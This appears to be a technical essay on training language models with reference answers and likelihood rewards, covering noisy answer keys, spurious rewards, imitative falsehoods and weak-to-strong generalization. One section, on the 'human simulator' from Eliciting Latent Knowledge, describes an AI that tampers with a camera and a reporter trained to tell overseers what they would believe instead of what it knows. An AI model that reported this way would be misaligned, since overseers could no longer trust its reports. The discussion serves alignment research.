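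Long agent tasks are difficult for a different reason. An agent acts repeatedly in an environment such as a website or a computer system, and Yang and colleagues point out that such tasks may have several valid outcomes. They may also have a huge number of valid routes to the same outcome. Ten independent subtasks can be done in 3,628,800 orders, and a recording of one expert shows only one of them. Suppose the expert books a hotel and then a train, but the policy books the train first. The expert's remaining actions respond to screens that the policy never sees, so their probability under the policy is weak evidence of whether the policy is doing well.

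A reference for the result avoids this problem. If an agent is searching for a fact, the fact can be the reference, whatever route the agent takes to it. For tasks that change something in the environment, Yang and colleagues describe rewards based on the observable result, such as whether a program runs. These rewards need no reference text, but someone must specify which results count as success.

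### A reference for each step

Most references record an author's final result but not how they reached it. A published poem comes without its drafts, and the olympiad solutions in OmniMath leave out much of the reasoning. With a reference for each step, training could reward good reasoning even when the final answer is wrong, but paying people to write or label steps is expensive.

In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the policy write these references itself. They show it a question and the known answer, and ask for several reasoning traces that lead to that answer. They discard any trace with the wrong format and compute the log-probability of the answer after each remaining trace. The trace that gives the answer the highest log-probability becomes the reference, or "gold" trace.

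The policy then attempts the question without seeing the answer, and the training program cuts the policy's trace into steps of equal length. After each step except the last, the program measures how much the policy's work so far raises the log-probability of the rest of the gold trace. Since the policy may be ahead of the gold trace or behind it, the program tries several starting points in the gold trace and keeps the largest gain. The last step's score is the log-probability of the known answer, and later steps count more than earlier ones. Training uses these scores only when every attempt at the question fails. Otherwise, it uses an ordinary outcome reward.

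The method assumes that the trace that makes the answer most probable also contains the best reasoning. This is much riskier here than for an ordinary reference-likelihood reward, because the policy has seen the answer. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.7 after a carefully reasoned trace, but 0.98 after a trace with a weak argument that states the answer outright. The filter keeps the weak argument. Zhong and colleagues recognise that traces written with the answer in view may be flawed or trivial, but their filter can't reliably remove them.

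They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on two of the datasets above and averaged the verdicts of three model judges:

| Training | DROP (%) | MedicalQA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.5 | 21.8 |
| SFT | 64.6 | 21.3 |
| VeriFree | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| RLPR | 67.6 | 22.9 |
| SFT, then a word-overlap reward | 68.4 | 22.4 |
| P2S | 70.7 | 24.3 |

On DROP, P2S beats the next-best method by 2.3 points, and its lead is similar with a three-billion-parameter model. The evidence on medicine is much weaker, because each figure has a standard error of about one point with 2,000 test questions, and one of the three judges rated the untrained model above P2S (27.0 to 25.9).

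When Zhong and colleagues removed the filter and picked the gold trace at random, accuracy on DROP fell to 66.2%, below the 68.4% they got with no step reward. So following a poor trace seems to be worse than following none, and the filter, though weak, must be selecting better traces on average than random selection does.

Cai and colleagues provide further evidence that models often explain known answers badly. In one baseline, the original model wrote a rationale for each expert answer and was then trained with SFT on both. This scored 12.5% on Countdown, compared with 40.7% for SFT on the answers alone. On DeepMath, it helped the seven-billion-parameter model (48.6% against 42.3%) but hurt the three-billion-parameter one (32.3% against 39.0%). A model may need to be fairly capable before it can turn an answer into useful steps.

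### References that are too hard

A correct and complete reference can still be useless if the policy is too weak. Suppose a proof depends on a theorem that the policy doesn't know how to apply. None of the policy's traces will use the theorem, so the probability reward will be close to zero for all of them. The log-probability reward will still vary, but mostly because some traces happen to use notation closer to the reference's, so training would reinforce that notation. Cai and colleagues suspect that the likelihood reward failed on Countdown because the untrained model's probabilities were uninformative.

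Supervised fine-tuning on the hard solutions doesn't solve the problem either. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, found that a model trained directly on human olympiad solutions did substantially worse than one trained with their method, both before and after reinforcement learning. They think the model can't imitate arguments too unlike its own reasoning.

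The ReGFT method gives the model a problem and, as a hint, the first 80% of the sentences in the human solution, which usually leaves out the final answer. The model then has to work out a full solution of its own, which a rule-based verifier checks. Fine-tuning uses the correct solutions, found with or without the hint, to problems the original model solved less than 25% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, with a right-or-wrong reward.

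Wu and colleagues first tested how much the hints help by sampling 64 attempts per OmniMath problem from Qwen3-4B, with and without hints. The model solved 68.6% of the problems at least once without hints and 70.8% with them. It solved 5.9% (about 260 problems) only with hints and 3.6% only without them. Some of the 260 are therefore probably luck, since another 64 attempts without hints would also have solved some new problems. About a quarter of the problems remained unsolved either way, even though the hints contained most of a correct solution.

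Wu and colleagues give two reasons for this. The model doesn't always understand advanced human arguments, and the verifier can't reliably assess proofs, so it rejects some correct work.

The next table shows accuracy after reinforcement learning. BeyondAIME is a harder set of 100 competition problems.

| Starting model | Attempts per problem in training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) |
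| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 16 | 63.2 | 54.3 | 36.1 |
| Fine-tuned on its own correct solutions | 16 | 66.2 | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| ReGFT | 16 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 37.4 |
| Original | 64 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
| Fine-tuned on its own correct solutions | 64 | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| ReGFT | 64 | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

With 64 attempts, ReGFT beats the original starting point on all three tests, but by only 0.5 to 2.9 points. Raising the number of attempts from 16 to 64 helped the original model more, by 3.7 to 6.2 points. The hints seem to make hard references more useful, but the effect is modest, and extra computation can achieve much of the same gain.

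ReGFT also needs a verifier to select the solutions for fine-tuning and to reward the policy afterwards. A reference-likelihood reward might replace the verifier in both places, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this. If a hint contained most of the solution, the remaining text would be easy to predict even after poor reasoning.

### Targets from the model's own answers

When no human reference exists, a model can try to write one by comparing its own attempts. In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026), the policy answers each prompt eight times. A frozen copy of the original model reads the eight answers, but not the prompt, and combines them into a pseudo-reference. The researchers hope that different answers get different parts right, and that disagreements between them show where the model is unsure.

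In mathematics, the reward is 1 if an attempt's final answer matches the pseudo-reference's. For open-ended questions, Jayalath and colleagues have the frozen model turn the pseudo-reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o judges each attempt against the criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria the attempt meets.

Combining answers can be more accurate than picking the most popular one. On MATH-500, the pseudo-references from Qwen3-4B were right 85% of the time, compared with 81% for a majority vote. When the frozen model was given only one attempt, accuracy was 80%, so the benefit seems to come from comparing several. On about 1% of questions, the pseudo-reference was right even though all eight attempts were wrong.

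The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians have written grading criteria. Jayalath and colleagues kept 500 conversations for testing and trained on the rest with pseudo-references, without using the physicians' criteria. Training improved scores by up to 30% relative to the original model across three models with four to eight billion parameters. The largest gain on MATH-500 was 33%, but the models trained on the test questions, without the answers.

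Training on the model's own criteria worked about as well as training on the physicians' criteria for two of the three models. This may be because small models have many general habits to improve, such as asking about symptoms, and a model can work out criteria for these without a physician. If so, expert criteria should matter more for stronger models and for rarer conditions. GPT-4o also applied the physicians' criteria in the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o accepts.

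The method's gains level off as the policy improves, because its eight answers become more alike and leave fewer disagreements to resolve. Still, the trained policy surpassed its initial pseudo-references in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The answers can also share an error. If all eight recommend an outdated dose, the pseudo-reference will probably recommend it too, and the criteria may then penalise an answer with the correct dose. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

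In such training, people still choose the prompts, the original model and the judge, and they write the instructions for combining answers and drafting criteria, but they no longer say what a good answer to any particular question is. The criteria are short and readable, so a physician could strike out a dangerous one much faster than they could write a full reference. However, the program drafts new criteria whenever a prompt comes up in training, and there are thousands of conversations, so a physician could check only a small sample.

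## What does the model learn when references are wrong?

A reference-likelihood reward strengthens any reasoning that makes the reference more probable, whether or not the reference is correct. A wrong reference can therefore reward a mistake and penalise the reasoning that avoids it. The damage depends heavily on whether the errors form a pattern and whether the policy already tends to make them.

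### A wrong answer key

Suppose a question asks how many seats are in eight rows of seven. The answer is 56, but whoever wrote the answer key counted six rows and put 42. The policy writes one correct reasoning trace that leads to 56, after which "42" has probability 0.01. It writes another trace that repeats the miscount, after which "42" has probability 0.6.

| Reward | After the sound trace | After the flawed trace |
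| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Log-probability | −4.6 | −0.5 |
| Verifier with the same key, on average | 0.01 | 0.6 |

All three rewards favour the flawed trace, so a wrong key is no special weakness of likelihood rewards.

A judge without the key might work out that the answer is 56 and reward the sound trace. But judges also make mistakes, and judges can get worse as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier without references that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. In another study it covers, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A key with a few errors may therefore still be a better choice than a judge.

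The two likelihood rewards train the policy differently on the sound trace. The log-probability reward's imitation term trains it to write "42" right after correctly deriving 56. VeriFree's weighting almost removes that term here. Zhou and colleagues introduced the weighting to stop correct answers from following bad reasoning, but it also gives good reasoning some protection from a wrong reference answer.

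Even when every trace is sound, some will make "42" slightly less improbable than others. The log-probability reward magnifies these differences, so training still favours whichever sound trace gives the author's wrong answer the highest probability.

### Random and systematic error

Errors in references can be random, such as typos, or systematic, such as a misconception that many authors share. A model can learn a misconception because it recurs, but it can't predict typos, so with enough examples it may learn to ignore them. How much it ignores them depends on the reward.

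Suppose the training set contains many questions of one kind, and 80% of the references say A while 20% say B. The model can't tell which questions will have which reference. If it gives A a probability of p and B a probability of 1 − p, its average log-probability reward is

0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is 0.8/p − 0.2/(1 − p), which is positive for small p, falls as p rises and reaches zero at p = 0.8. The log-probability reward is therefore highest when the model copies the authors' 80/20 split. The average probability reward is

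0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p,

which rises all the way to p = 1, so the best policy always answers A. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the average probability reward from 0.68 to 0.79 but lowers the average log-probability reward from −0.50 to −0.93.

If A is right and the B references are slips, the probability reward trains the model to stop answering B. The log-probability reward trains it to answer B in a fifth of samples, though a model that always picks its most probable answer will still answer A. If B is right, most authors share an error, and neither reward corrects it. The probability reward removes the correct answer completely, while the log-probability reward leaves it at 20%.

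Conflicting references also affect the reasoning. A policy could produce the 80/20 split by arguing firmly for A in 80% of its traces and for B in the rest. But the plain log-probability reward scores each trace separately, so a trace that commits to A gets a very low reward whenever the reference is B. If every trace puts 99% on its chosen answer, the average reward is −1.48, compared with −0.50 when every trace leaves the answer at 80/20. The reward thus favours traces that leave the answer uncertain. JEPO reduces this problem by averaging the probability over several traces before taking the logarithm.

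All of this assumes the model can't memorise the references for individual questions. If it sees the same question and reference many times, both rewards are highest when it gives that reference a probability of 1, even if the reference is wrong. Random errors cancel only if the model learns something that holds across questions.

### How often experts get the reference wrong

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. On 12 June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that the update addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

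The 42% can include errors in the questions as well as the answers, so it isn't the share of wrong answers. According to systems-analysis.ru, the new version changed both problem statements and the procedures for evaluating answers. FrontierMath is much harder than most training sets, which makes errors more likely, but few training sets get as much expert attention.

Easier material can also have high error rates. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs English questions with human-written database queries, and found errors in 372 (62%). For a separate BIRD test set, they used Arcwise's corrections, which changed 161 of 498 examples (32%). *Checking the Checkers* reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of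 the labels in PRM800K, which mark individual steps of mathematical reasoning as right or wrong.

Other answer keys are correct but incomplete. Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem in a large mathematics set, and 9.0% of the stored keys lacked at least one of the valid answers it found.

Error rates are harder to estimate for long references, because a proof can have one bad step and a poem can be poor without being wrong.

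### Training on corrupted answers

Researchers have measured the damage by replacing correct answers with wrong ones before training. The most useful experiment for understanding the cause is in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who did not write the survey above. They trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. The wrong reference answers were strings the model was very unlikely to write in one condition, and wrong answers it had just produced in the other.

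The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three broader tests of science and general knowledge. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on the mathematics tests and 27.7% on the broader tests.

| Share of wrong keys | Mathematics, unlikely wrong answers (%) | Mathematics, the model's own errors (%) | Broader tests, unlikely wrong answers (%) | Broader tests, the model's own errors (%) |
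| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

If the answer key is wrong and the model never writes the key's answer, all its attempts get 0 and it learns nothing from comparing them. The question is wasted but does little harm. With 90% of the keys wrong in this way, the 80 correct ones still raised the mathematics score by more than 11 points. If the model does write the wrong answer, training reinforces the reasoning behind it. When 90% of the keys were wrong in this second way, the model ended up worse than before training.

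A wrong answer key can also give mostly correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained on its own majority answers, only 37% of which were correct at the start. Even so, 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority answer and so correctly got 0.

Zhu and Kang trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with wrong answer keys taken from its own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. A model trained only on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts.

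Using random integers as keys did even more damage, lowering accuracy below that of the untrained model. The unlikely answers in the table had a milder effect, possibly because Yang, Zhu and colleagues always left at least a tenth of the keys correct. Random integers may also do more harm because a policy can occasionally match one by chance and be rewarded for the faulty reasoning that led to it.

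Natural errors in human references also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions of the 600 BIRD examples. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower when models trained on the uncorrected versions. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the case that matters here, because the errors were mistakes people made, not ones chosen to mislead the model.

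Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models tolerated more wrong keys. They also used the model's most common wrong answers as keys, mostly with 2,048 problems. With up to 30% of keys wrong, performance in most settings stayed close to that of models trained on correct keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. With 50% wrong, Llama models got worse, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which are rare in its earlier training data.

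The two results conflict less than they seem to. A loss of a point or two at 10% or 20% can still count as "close", and Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model could already solve in some of 16 attempts. The model could therefore already produce the correct reasoning for every problem, and learning from the correctly labelled problems could strengthen that reasoning on the others.

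They also found that Llama fitted wrong mathematics answers about as quickly as right ones, often with reasoning that didn't support the answer. Further training on mathematical text, followed by SFT on full reasoning traces, let a small Llama model improve even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong. SFT on the traces alone wasn't enough at that error rate. Tolerance for wrong references may therefore depend on good reasoning data from elsewhere.

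### Was the noise really harmless?

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it was rewarded for wrong answers, or even at random. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the same rewards, so the Qwen result doesn't show that the accuracy of references is unimportant in general.

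Zhu and Kang sampled 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the set. Some were valid alternatives to the key, and others matched it in a different format. This weakens the claim about wrong answers, but it can't explain the gains from random rewards, which don't depend on the answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes those gains mainly to memorised test problems. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, when given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems, only correct rewards gave consistent improvements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. On a test without leaked problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved only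 slightly, and on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

Memorisation may be only part of the explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that a model can be good at a task without having seen the test, and that this skill also helps it benefit from poor rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy. It argues that under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the policy's outputs are, without using any information in the reward.

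The cause is still disputed, but none of these explanations supports using wrong references. If a random reward helps almost as much as a correct one, the experiment provides little evidence about what the model learned from the answers. The same concern applies to likelihood rewards, since most experiments on them used Qwen models, often tested on MATH-500. Memorisation could have inflated their gains over untrained models, though it matters less when comparing two rewards on the same model.

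### The missing test of likelihood rewards

None of these corrupted-answer experiments used a likelihood reward. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers work up to September 2026, also includes no likelihood rewards in its table of training outcomes under verifier errors, so what follows is inference.

For short answers, the results should carry over fairly well to VeriFree, whose reward equals an exact-match verifier's on average. The policy would learn almost nothing from a wrong reference that it almost never writes, because the reward would be near zero. Wrong references that match the model's own errors would do the most harm, as in the table.

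I expect the log-probability reward to do worse when the references are unlikely wrong answers. Its imitation term, like SFT, would train the model to write those answers, which a right-or-wrong reward ignored. It might do better when most references share an error, because it leaves the correct minority answer some probability. Repeating the 800-problem experiment with VeriFree, the log-probability reward, and SFT would be an easy way to test both predictions.

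A long reference is usually wrong only in places. If a reference proof contains a mistake, a trace that avoids it makes the mistaken tokens less probable and so loses reward. Training would favour a trace that repeats the mistake, unless the better trace makes up the loss by making other parts of the proof more probable. If the scoring model predicts each token using the earlier reference tokens as well as the trace, the penalty may shrink after the first few wrong tokens, because these make the rest of the mistake easier to predict.

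### Imitative falsehoods

The worry that models learn human errors is older than these rewards. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans defined imitative falsehoods as false answers that a model gives because they are likely under its training data. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a common false answer is that you may get arthritis.

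The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, as one would expect if getting better at predicting human text includes getting better at predicting human mistakes. The 58% understates how truthful models of the time were in general, because the researchers chose many of the questions after seeing a model fail on them.

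Likelihood rewards can recreate this problem in reasoning. If most references say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a reasoning trace that includes the medical evidence against this makes those references less probable and so receives less reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider it an advantage that the log-probability reward matches the pretraining objective. For common misconceptions, this match is a drawback, because the model learned the falsehoods by training on that objective.

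People can often recognise a better answer than the one most authors write, and later results suggest that training on their judgements can correct errors that imitation leaves in place. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than its predecessor's base version, but improved a lot after training with human feedback.

Zhu and Kang's experiment also shows why a familiar error is easy to reinforce. When the keys were the model's own mistakes, its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, and its outputs became shorter and less varied. They call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model is rewarded for reasoning it already prefers and has less incentive to try anything else. The wrong keys came from the model rather than from people, but a model has likely already learned the misconceptions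 that people often repeat.

### Repairing the references

One partial remedy is to collect several references for each question. This helps with occasional mistakes, and the pooled target may even be better than any single author's reference. But someone has to decide whether two references disagree in substance, which is easy for numbers and hard for legal memos. They also have to decide whether the references are independent, because if five textbook authors copied a claim from a sixth, their agreement reflects only one opinion.

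Filtering takes fewer resources, but the obvious filters can fail badly. A standard method from image classification keeps the examples with the lowest loss, on the theory that correct labels are easier to fit. When Yang, Zhu and colleagues tried this with half the keys replaced by the model's own errors, the mathematics score fell from 35.5% to 18.1%. In reinforcement learning, a low loss often just means that all attempts got the same reward, so the filter keeps questions the model can't learn from. A filter based on a reference's likelihood would have a related flaw, because it would discard wrong answers and also correct ones that the model assigns a low likelihood.

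Their own method replaces a key with the model's majority answer if that answer has been stable and is becoming more common. With half the keys wrong, this raised the mathematics score from 35.5% to 41.9% when the wrong keys were the model's own errors, and from 36.1% to 44.9% when they were unlikely answers. More than 90% of the majority answers it selected were correct. With 90% of the keys replaced by the model's own errors, the score was only 25.1%, about the same as with no training. The method also relies on counting identical answers, which isn't possible with proofs or stories, and a shared misconception could easily become the majority answer.

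Another approach leaves the references unchanged and adjusts the training for an estimated error rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes a correction of this kind. When Zhu and Kang tested it, it didn't recover the accuracy lost to wrong answer keys, even with the true error rate. The correction assumes that errors don't depend on the question, but people and models tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of question.

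Audits address the errors directly but take expert time. For BIRD, one member of Zhu and Kang's team proposed each correction, another checked it, and a third person helped settle disagreements. FrontierMath is much harder to audit because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. At three hours each, one pass through the original 350 problems would take 1,050 hours. Epoch AI used AI to flag suspect problems before human review. This directs experts to the most likely errors but may miss problems where the AI makes the same mistake as the problem's author.

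Which problems researchers check can matter as much as how many they check. *Checking the Checkers* covers a study of majority-vote training in which obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.

An audit can also miss errors that its reviewers share. If two reviewers both think that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, they would approve a reference that says so, and there would be no disagreement for a third reviewer to settle. To catch the error, one of them would have to look up the medical evidence.

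## Can a model trained toward human references surpass their authors?

A reference can be free of mistakes and still be worse than the answer the policy could have given. Training toward such references may limit the policy to their authors' level. This limit is a serious problem for open-ended answers. It matters less when the authors make different mistakes, and least when the reference records what actually happened.

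### The ceiling argument

A likelihood reward is highest when the policy copies the authors' spread of answers or always gives their most common one, as the 80/20 example showed. Neither strategy produces an answer better than any author's. Suppose 70% of the doctors who write references would treat a condition with drug A and 30% with drug B, and the policy works out that drug C, which none of them would choose, is better. A trace that predicts the doctors perfectly, giving A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, earns a higher average reward than one that concludes C is better and gives it 0.9, leaving 0.07 for A and 0.03 for B.

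| Trace | Average probability reward | Average log-probability reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts the doctors | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| Argues for drug C | 0.058 | −2.91 |

The better answer doesn't just go unrewarded. Training makes the reasoning behind it less likely.

The argument is weak when an answer is simply right or wrong. A policy cannot improve on a correct count of seats, but it can surpass the author of the answer key by getting more questions right. The ceiling matters for proofs, treatment plans and stories, where one acceptable answer can be much better than another.

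Judges have limits too. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper on training AI research agents to work with people, point out that a reward model trained on non-experts' rankings is limited by those raters' ability. But people can often recognise a better answer than they can write, so the cap a judge puts on the reward is usually higher than the cap set by a reference's author. References therefore need some other advantage to take a model further than judges can.

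### Human simulators

The ceiling argument resembles a problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In this problem, an AI runs a vault and protects a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

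Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence, hoping it would also answer honestly about scenes people can't understand.

To show how this could fail, they suppose that the AI and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables and the probabilities that link them. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts what the AI has inferred into the person's variables and answers from those. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan alone. Both answer the simple questions correctly. If the camera shows a false image that would fool a person, the direct translator reports the tampering, but the human simulator says the diamond is safe.

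The direct translator can't fit the training labels better than the human simulator, because people wrote the labels. When every label is right, the two reporters fit equally well. If a person makes even one mistake, the human simulator fits better, because it predicts the mistake.

Likelihood rewards have the same bias. Suppose a scan shows a small tumour that most radiologists would miss, and the reference report doesn't mention it. A trace that identifies the tumour makes the report less probable, while a trace that predicts what a radiologist would write makes it more probable. The bias is probably stronger for a written report than for a yes-or-no label, because the report also contains its author's wording, emphasis and omissions. A policy can therefore earn more reward by modelling the author even when the author is right.

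This shows that a human simulator could develop, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find a single plausible counterexample. Changes to the training objective have been hard to defend by that standard. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the AI's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of it. But a human simulator could use that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the AI's state without reporting what the AI knows.

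A reasoning trace offers some protection, because a reader might notice a line such as "a radiologist would overlook this". That protection disappears if the policy stops writing traces, as models did when trained on long references with the log-probability reward.

### Better reasoning toward the same answer

One reply to the ceiling argument is that a reference specifies the answer but not the reasoning. Suppose a teacher solves a counting problem by listing all the cases and writes 47 in the answer key. The policy finds a formula that also gives 47. The reward compares the policy's traces with each other, not with the teacher's working, so it can strengthen a method the teacher didn't know. The formula also works on a version of the problem with ten million cases, where listing them all is impractical.

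For this to happen, the training problems have to favour the better method. If every problem has only a few cases, listing them earns as much reward as the formula. The formula earns more on longer problems, where a list is more likely to contain a mistake. Someone has to supply correct answers to those longer problems, but the author can take a week over them or use a computer. A policy that then solves them in a minute has surpassed its author in speed, and perhaps in accuracy on problems the author wouldn't have a week to solve.

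The reply is much weaker for long references. A shorter proof by a different route would make most of the author's text harder to predict, so it would receive a lower reward. In fiction, the planner trained with VR-CLI improved, but readers still preferred the novelists' chapters. The experiments on short answers are closer to the favourable case, but they compared policies only with each other, not with the people who wrote the references, so for now the reply rests mainly on argument.

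### Pooling many authors

A model trained on many authors can also beat each of them by combining what they know. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove when this can happen. In their setting, questions come from a fixed distribution, and a randomly chosen expert answers each one. The model learns from unlimited data and can fit any pattern, so the probability it gives each answer is the average of the experts' probabilities. It achieves "transcendence" if its average score on some measure of quality is higher than the best expert's.

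If the model samples from the probabilities it has learned, it can't score higher on average than the best expert, because its average score is the average of the experts' scores. This is a formal version of the ceiling argument.

The result changes if the model samples at a low temperature, which shifts probability towards its most likely answers. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always gives its top answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling achieves transcendence exactly when this top answer scores higher on average than the best expert. This always holds in two of their cases. In the first, a single expert is usually right and otherwise answers at random. In the second, each expert is right about one group of questions and guesses on the rest, and the test includes questions from at least two groups.

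Suppose three experts each know a different one of three equally common subjects, and every question has four possible answers. On a history question, the historian is right and the others guess, so the right answer gets an average probability of (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5, and each wrong answer gets about 0.17. A model that samples from these probabilities is right half the time, as often as each expert is across all three subjects, but it would be right every time if it always gave the most probable answer.

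The same vote greatly reduces accuracy when experts share a misconception. If the two non-historians give the same wrong answer to a history question instead of guessing, the model gives that answer a probability of two thirds. If this happens in all three subjects, the model's top answer is always wrong, while each expert is still right a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next characters in records of games from Lichess, an online chess site. The training data included the moves and results but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths.

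At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. As the theory predicts, they didn't surpass the players they were trained on at ordinary temperatures. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Across 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits the idea that weak players often move sensibly and then make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

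The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' errors vary too little, and they found that moves in common positions were less varied in the data with higher cutoffs. This explanation is plausible, but three cutoffs are too few to test it well. Both successful models stopped at about 1500, so it's also possible that a small model playing without a board can't get much further.

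Likelihood rewards can combine many authors' answers in a similar way. The probability reward moves the policy towards the majority answer during training. With the log-probability reward, low-temperature sampling can select that answer after training. This should work best for short answers, because many authors can write exactly the same one. Two mathematicians rarely write the same proof, and choosing the most common next word at each step doesn't produce the proof that most mathematicians would prefer.

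Zhang and colleagues show that low-temperature sampling removes errors, but they say this isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. In the drug example, pooling would help the policy choose between A and B, but C would never win a vote.

### Stronger models and weaker labels

A policy also brings knowledge from its earlier training, and a weak reference may be enough to draw that knowledge out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels.

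Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

(accuracy with weak labels − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy).

If a small model scores 60%, and a large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the large model has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. If it had recovered none of the gap, it would have done no better than the small model.

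| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest models |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% for some small gaps |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The large models beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, so a supervisor's ability doesn't strictly limit the model it trains. But recovery was poorest on human preferences, the task closest to oversight. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human-level supervision will not be enough to align models much stronger than people.

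They also explain why more training may bring the ceiling back. With unlimited data, a model that fits weak labels would imitate them perfectly and recover none of the gap. They saw signs of this when the gap between the models was large, as accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. They needed the correct labels to identify that moment, so someone with only weak references wouldn't know when to stop.

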